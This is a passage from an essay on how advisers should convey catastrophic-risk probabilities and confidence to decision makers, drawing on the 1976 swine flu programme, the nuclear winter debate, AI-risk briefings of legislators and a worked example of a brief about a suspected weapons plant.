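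In a second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves, and using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. Training may correct this, since *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that a two-minute lesson improved officials' estimates. Warnings to leaders should therefore include numerical probabilities, but analysts need practice before providing them.

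There is less evidence about trust. Participants who read numbers felt slightly surer of their decisions, but the difference could have been due to chance. In separate experiments on the general public, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure lowered trust only a little, and that vague statements of uncertainty lowered it more. Officials who have to defend a decision might react differently.

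### Probability and confidence

A leader also needs to know how good the evidence is. Analysts may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because careful polling shows a tied race, or because they have not looked at the race. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. In their experiment with officials from the National War College, each part affected how participants judged a proposed action. The third part matters most to a government that can wait, because waiting helps little if nothing it learns would change its decision.

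In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush that Syria's reactor was part of a weapons programme ("Of course it is"), but that he had only low confidence in this judgement. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike. Hayden's confidence was low because the evidence of a weapons programme was thin, but Bush's requirement concerned how soon a weapon would be ready, which better evidence of a programme would not have changed.

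According to the National Intelligence University, American analysts did not explain the confidence levels they used in their mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule excludes sentences like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" because a hurried reader may remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

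### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a new strain of flu infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and few people under fifty had any immunity. *The Swine Flu Affair*, which the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later wrote for a new health secretary, reconstructs the government's response. Expert advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure aloud.

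David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote the memo on which President Gerald Ford based his decision. Under "Facts", he wrote that the new virus was related to one that had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. Under "Assumptions", he wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the same National Academies book, he listed four options and framed three to be rejected. The fourth was to vaccinate all 213 million Americans in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He called the choice "go or no go" because manufacturers needed to order eggs for the vaccine within two weeks.

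The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown". Mathews reasoned that this had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could later admit to having done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. He then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that he had not separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each was 2%, the chance of both was 0.04%, and the expected toll was 400 deaths. If each was 20%, the chance of both was 4%, and the expected toll was 40,000.

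Sencer's memo also made the programme hard to refuse. One of Ford's aides called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president turned the programme down. Ford's advisers discussed the political risks, including the chance that no pandemic would come. But nobody warned him about serious side effects, children's doses or insurance, and all three later caused trouble. Ford asked to hear from leading scientists, who endorsed the programme, and he announced it with the polio vaccine developers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

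The pandemic never came. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for harm. Health workers then vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December after finding more cases than they expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Several hundred people developed the syndrome and more than 30 died, according to the History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*. If all 213 million had taken the vaccine, the same rate would have meant about 140 deaths, though some of these people would have fallen ill anyway. Mass vaccination was easy to justify at the top of the advisers' range, but at the bottom the number of lives it could be expected to save was not far above the number of deaths it might cause.

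Sencer lost his job but never accepted that he had been wrong. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar argued that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They also wrote that the CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic and that someone on Mathews's staff had brought it up. Mathews's office did exaggerate the danger, but Sencer had put the 1918 deaths second on his list of facts.

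### Separating preparation from use

Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson is that Ford faced two decisions with different deadlines. Only the manufacturing decision depended on the supply of eggs, so the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked at the CDC's meeting what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered.

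Sencer's staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and in that time the flu could cross a city and travel by air to others. If people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators, the public would never forgive the CDC. In the lessons chapter of the National Academies' *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg answer that injections could have started automatically after a second outbreak of a stated size. Sceptical state officials told the two men that their states could have vaccinated residents within two months of such an outbreak, though that might still have been too slow for the first cities affected. Stockpiling would not have saved much money either, since $100 million of the cost was for the vaccine itself. But because the disease did not come, nobody would have suffered side effects from the vaccine.

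A government facing a hostile state can also separate the decision to prepare from the decision to act, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he prepared an air strike but ordered a blockade. But military preparation carries a risk that stockpiling vaccine does not, because moving aircraft may frighten an opponent into firing first.

The advisers' reasoning also left out the consequences of a false alarm. One of them described the choice to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table of four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as a failure of public health, while a programme without a pandemic counted as a success.

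### Nuclear winter, 1983

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere. They called this nuclear winter. Sagan described it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with many Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the scientific paper appeared. The finding implied that a country that struck first could lose its own harvests even if the victim never fired back.

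The dispute was partly about thresholds. The team calculated that as little as 100 megatons, a small fraction of the world's arsenals, might be enough to cause a nuclear winter if the bombs fell on cities. Sagan proposed that the superpowers cut their arsenals below the level that could cause one, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Critics replied that nobody could determine the threshold because nobody knew how much smoke would rise or how long it would stay up, and that the cold might increase gradually with the amount of smoke.

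The first model also left out winds, seasons and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a fuller model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter, though still dangerous for crops. Models from 2007 onwards predicted worse effects, because the smoke in them stayed in the upper atmosphere for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce.

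Governments responded differently to the warning. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter might be possible, but treated this as support for existing policy, including missile defence. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the nuclear winter models had encouraged him to seek disarmament, although he also had economic reasons.

Sagan's emphasis on a deep freeze made the warning memorable, but it also made a milder estimate look like a refutation. He lost more credibility in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so. That was weak evidence about burning cities, but it gave his critics an example that was easy to remember. A forecast that gave probabilities for a range of outcomes, from poor harvests to a deep freeze, would have been easier to revise.

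### Briefing legislators about AI

Advisers who warn legislators about AI face disagreement over both the kind of danger and its likelihood. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both sign. Leaving out a probability helped to collect signatures, but legislators could not use the statement to decide how much precaution was justified.

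Later that year the US Senate held closed forums at which experts briefed senators on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In Britain the campaign group ControlAI briefed members of parliament individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Their signatures suggest that the briefings won support, though some signatories may have agreed already. The signatures do not show what probabilities legislators heard or whether they understood them.

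Some recent work starts with the disagreement instead of seeking a statement everyone can sign. *Converging Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists after workshops with more than 300 people, sorts opinion about AI into three views. In the first, AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distraction. In the second, it is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, that fallible institutions will misuse. In the third, it may become an autonomous power that escapes human control. The federation concentrates on the second and third views because it thinks they show the global risks best. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work.

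The federation suggests that officials ask five questions about any proposal: who or what it treats as the actor, which evidence and precedents it relies on, which risk it addresses, what evidence would support or challenge that risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. The last two resemble the question Alexander asked in 1976. Another approach is to look for aims that people with different forecasts can share. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two: a world in which people keep meaningful control as they live alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build it.

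Neither approach gives a minister the probability needed to decide on preventive action. An adviser could estimate one by weighting each view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser gives the three views weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is zero under the first, 1% under the second and 20% under the third. The overall chance is 6.5%, and 6 of those points come from the third view. The minister should hear both figures, because the total alone doesn't show that experts disagree, and being told only that they disagree gives no sense of how large the danger is. The breakdown also helps officials choose what evidence to look for, since almost nothing they learned about the first two views would change the total unless it also changed the weight of the third.

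### What a sound brief contains

A warning about a catastrophic risk should fit on a page or two, with the evidence attached. It needs seven things:

1. The probability of the danger over a stated period, as a number with a range, and the forecasters' past record if they have one.
2. The harm the danger would most likely do, with the worst case given separately and with its own probability.
3. The adviser's confidence and the reasons for it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also ask analysts to be clear about assumptions, and the brief should point out any assumption that would change the advice if it were wrong.
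4. Several options that a sensible person could choose, including waiting.
5. The main second-order effects of each option, with a probability and a size for each.
6. The events that would trigger action, and those that would cancel it.
7. The cost of acting if the danger turns out not to be real.

People who disagree about the advice should each put their own estimates in the brief. If the military puts the chance of retaliation at 10% and the diplomats put it at 30%, the leader needs to see both numbers and the reason for the gap. Averaging them to 20% would hide the disagreement that most needs resolving.

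### One warning, written twice

Suppose a government suspects that a plant in a hostile state is secretly making a weapon for an attack. The numbers are those of the decision rule, with one unit of harm standing for a thousand deaths. A bad brief might read:

> There is a serious possibility that the plant is making a weapon that could kill a million people. This government killed thousands in the last war. We are running out of time to stop it, and you must decide this week. We can do nothing and accept the danger, send a protest, which has failed before, or destroy the plant. We cannot rule out retaliation but expect to manage it. We recommend destroying the plant.

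Nearly every sentence could be true. But the leader cannot tell whether "serious possibility" means 5% or 50%, and the old war says little about this plant. Two of the three options are there only to lose. "Cannot rule out" could describe any chance of retaliation at all, and the adviser does not explain why the deadline is this week. A better brief might read:

> We put the chance that the plant is making a weapon for an attack on us at about 10%, and our analysts' estimates range from 5% to 15%. The attack would probably kill about a million people. Our confidence is low, because we have good photographs of the plant but only one source on its purpose. A year of inspections should settle the question, and we do not think the weapon could be ready sooner. Bombing the plant now would remove only about 30% of the danger, because they could rebuild it. The raid would kill about 10,000 people.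 We see a 15% chance of retaliation that would kill about 100,000 more, though some of us say 10% and others 30%. We could instead demand inspections and bomb the plant only if they confirm the weapon. By then a raid would remove only 10% of the danger, with the same losses and the same risk of retaliation. If the plant is harmless, as it probably is, bombing it now would kill about 25,000 people on average, counting the risk of retaliation, without preventing an attack. We recommend inspections and quiet preparations for a raid. If they expel the inspectors or move material out of the plant, we will bring you a new estimate within a day. If the inspectors account for all the material, we will end the preparations.

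The adviser could attach a table of the lives that each option would save on average, after subtracting the deaths it would cause. The low case combines a 5% chance of danger with a 30% chance of retaliation, and the high case combines a 15% chance of danger with a 10% chance of retaliation.

| Option | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb now | −25,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
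| Inspect, then bomb if confirmed | 3,000 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the central case, the 2,500-life gap between the first two options is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so it should not decide the choice. The stronger reason for inspections is that they do better than doing nothing in all three cases, while bombing now could do great harm.

The adviser should still warn in the brief that the advice assumes inspectors would find a real weapon. If they would find it only two times in three, the central figure for inspections falls to 5,000, the same as for bombing now. The leader can then ask how often inspectors have missed such a plant before.

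A probability would be a poor trigger for the raid. With the other central figures unchanged, bombing now becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 11%, only one point above the estimate. A leader who wants to attack could press analysts for that extra point, and they might sincerely convince themselves that it was justified. The expulsion of inspectors would be a better trigger because it is much harder to dispute.
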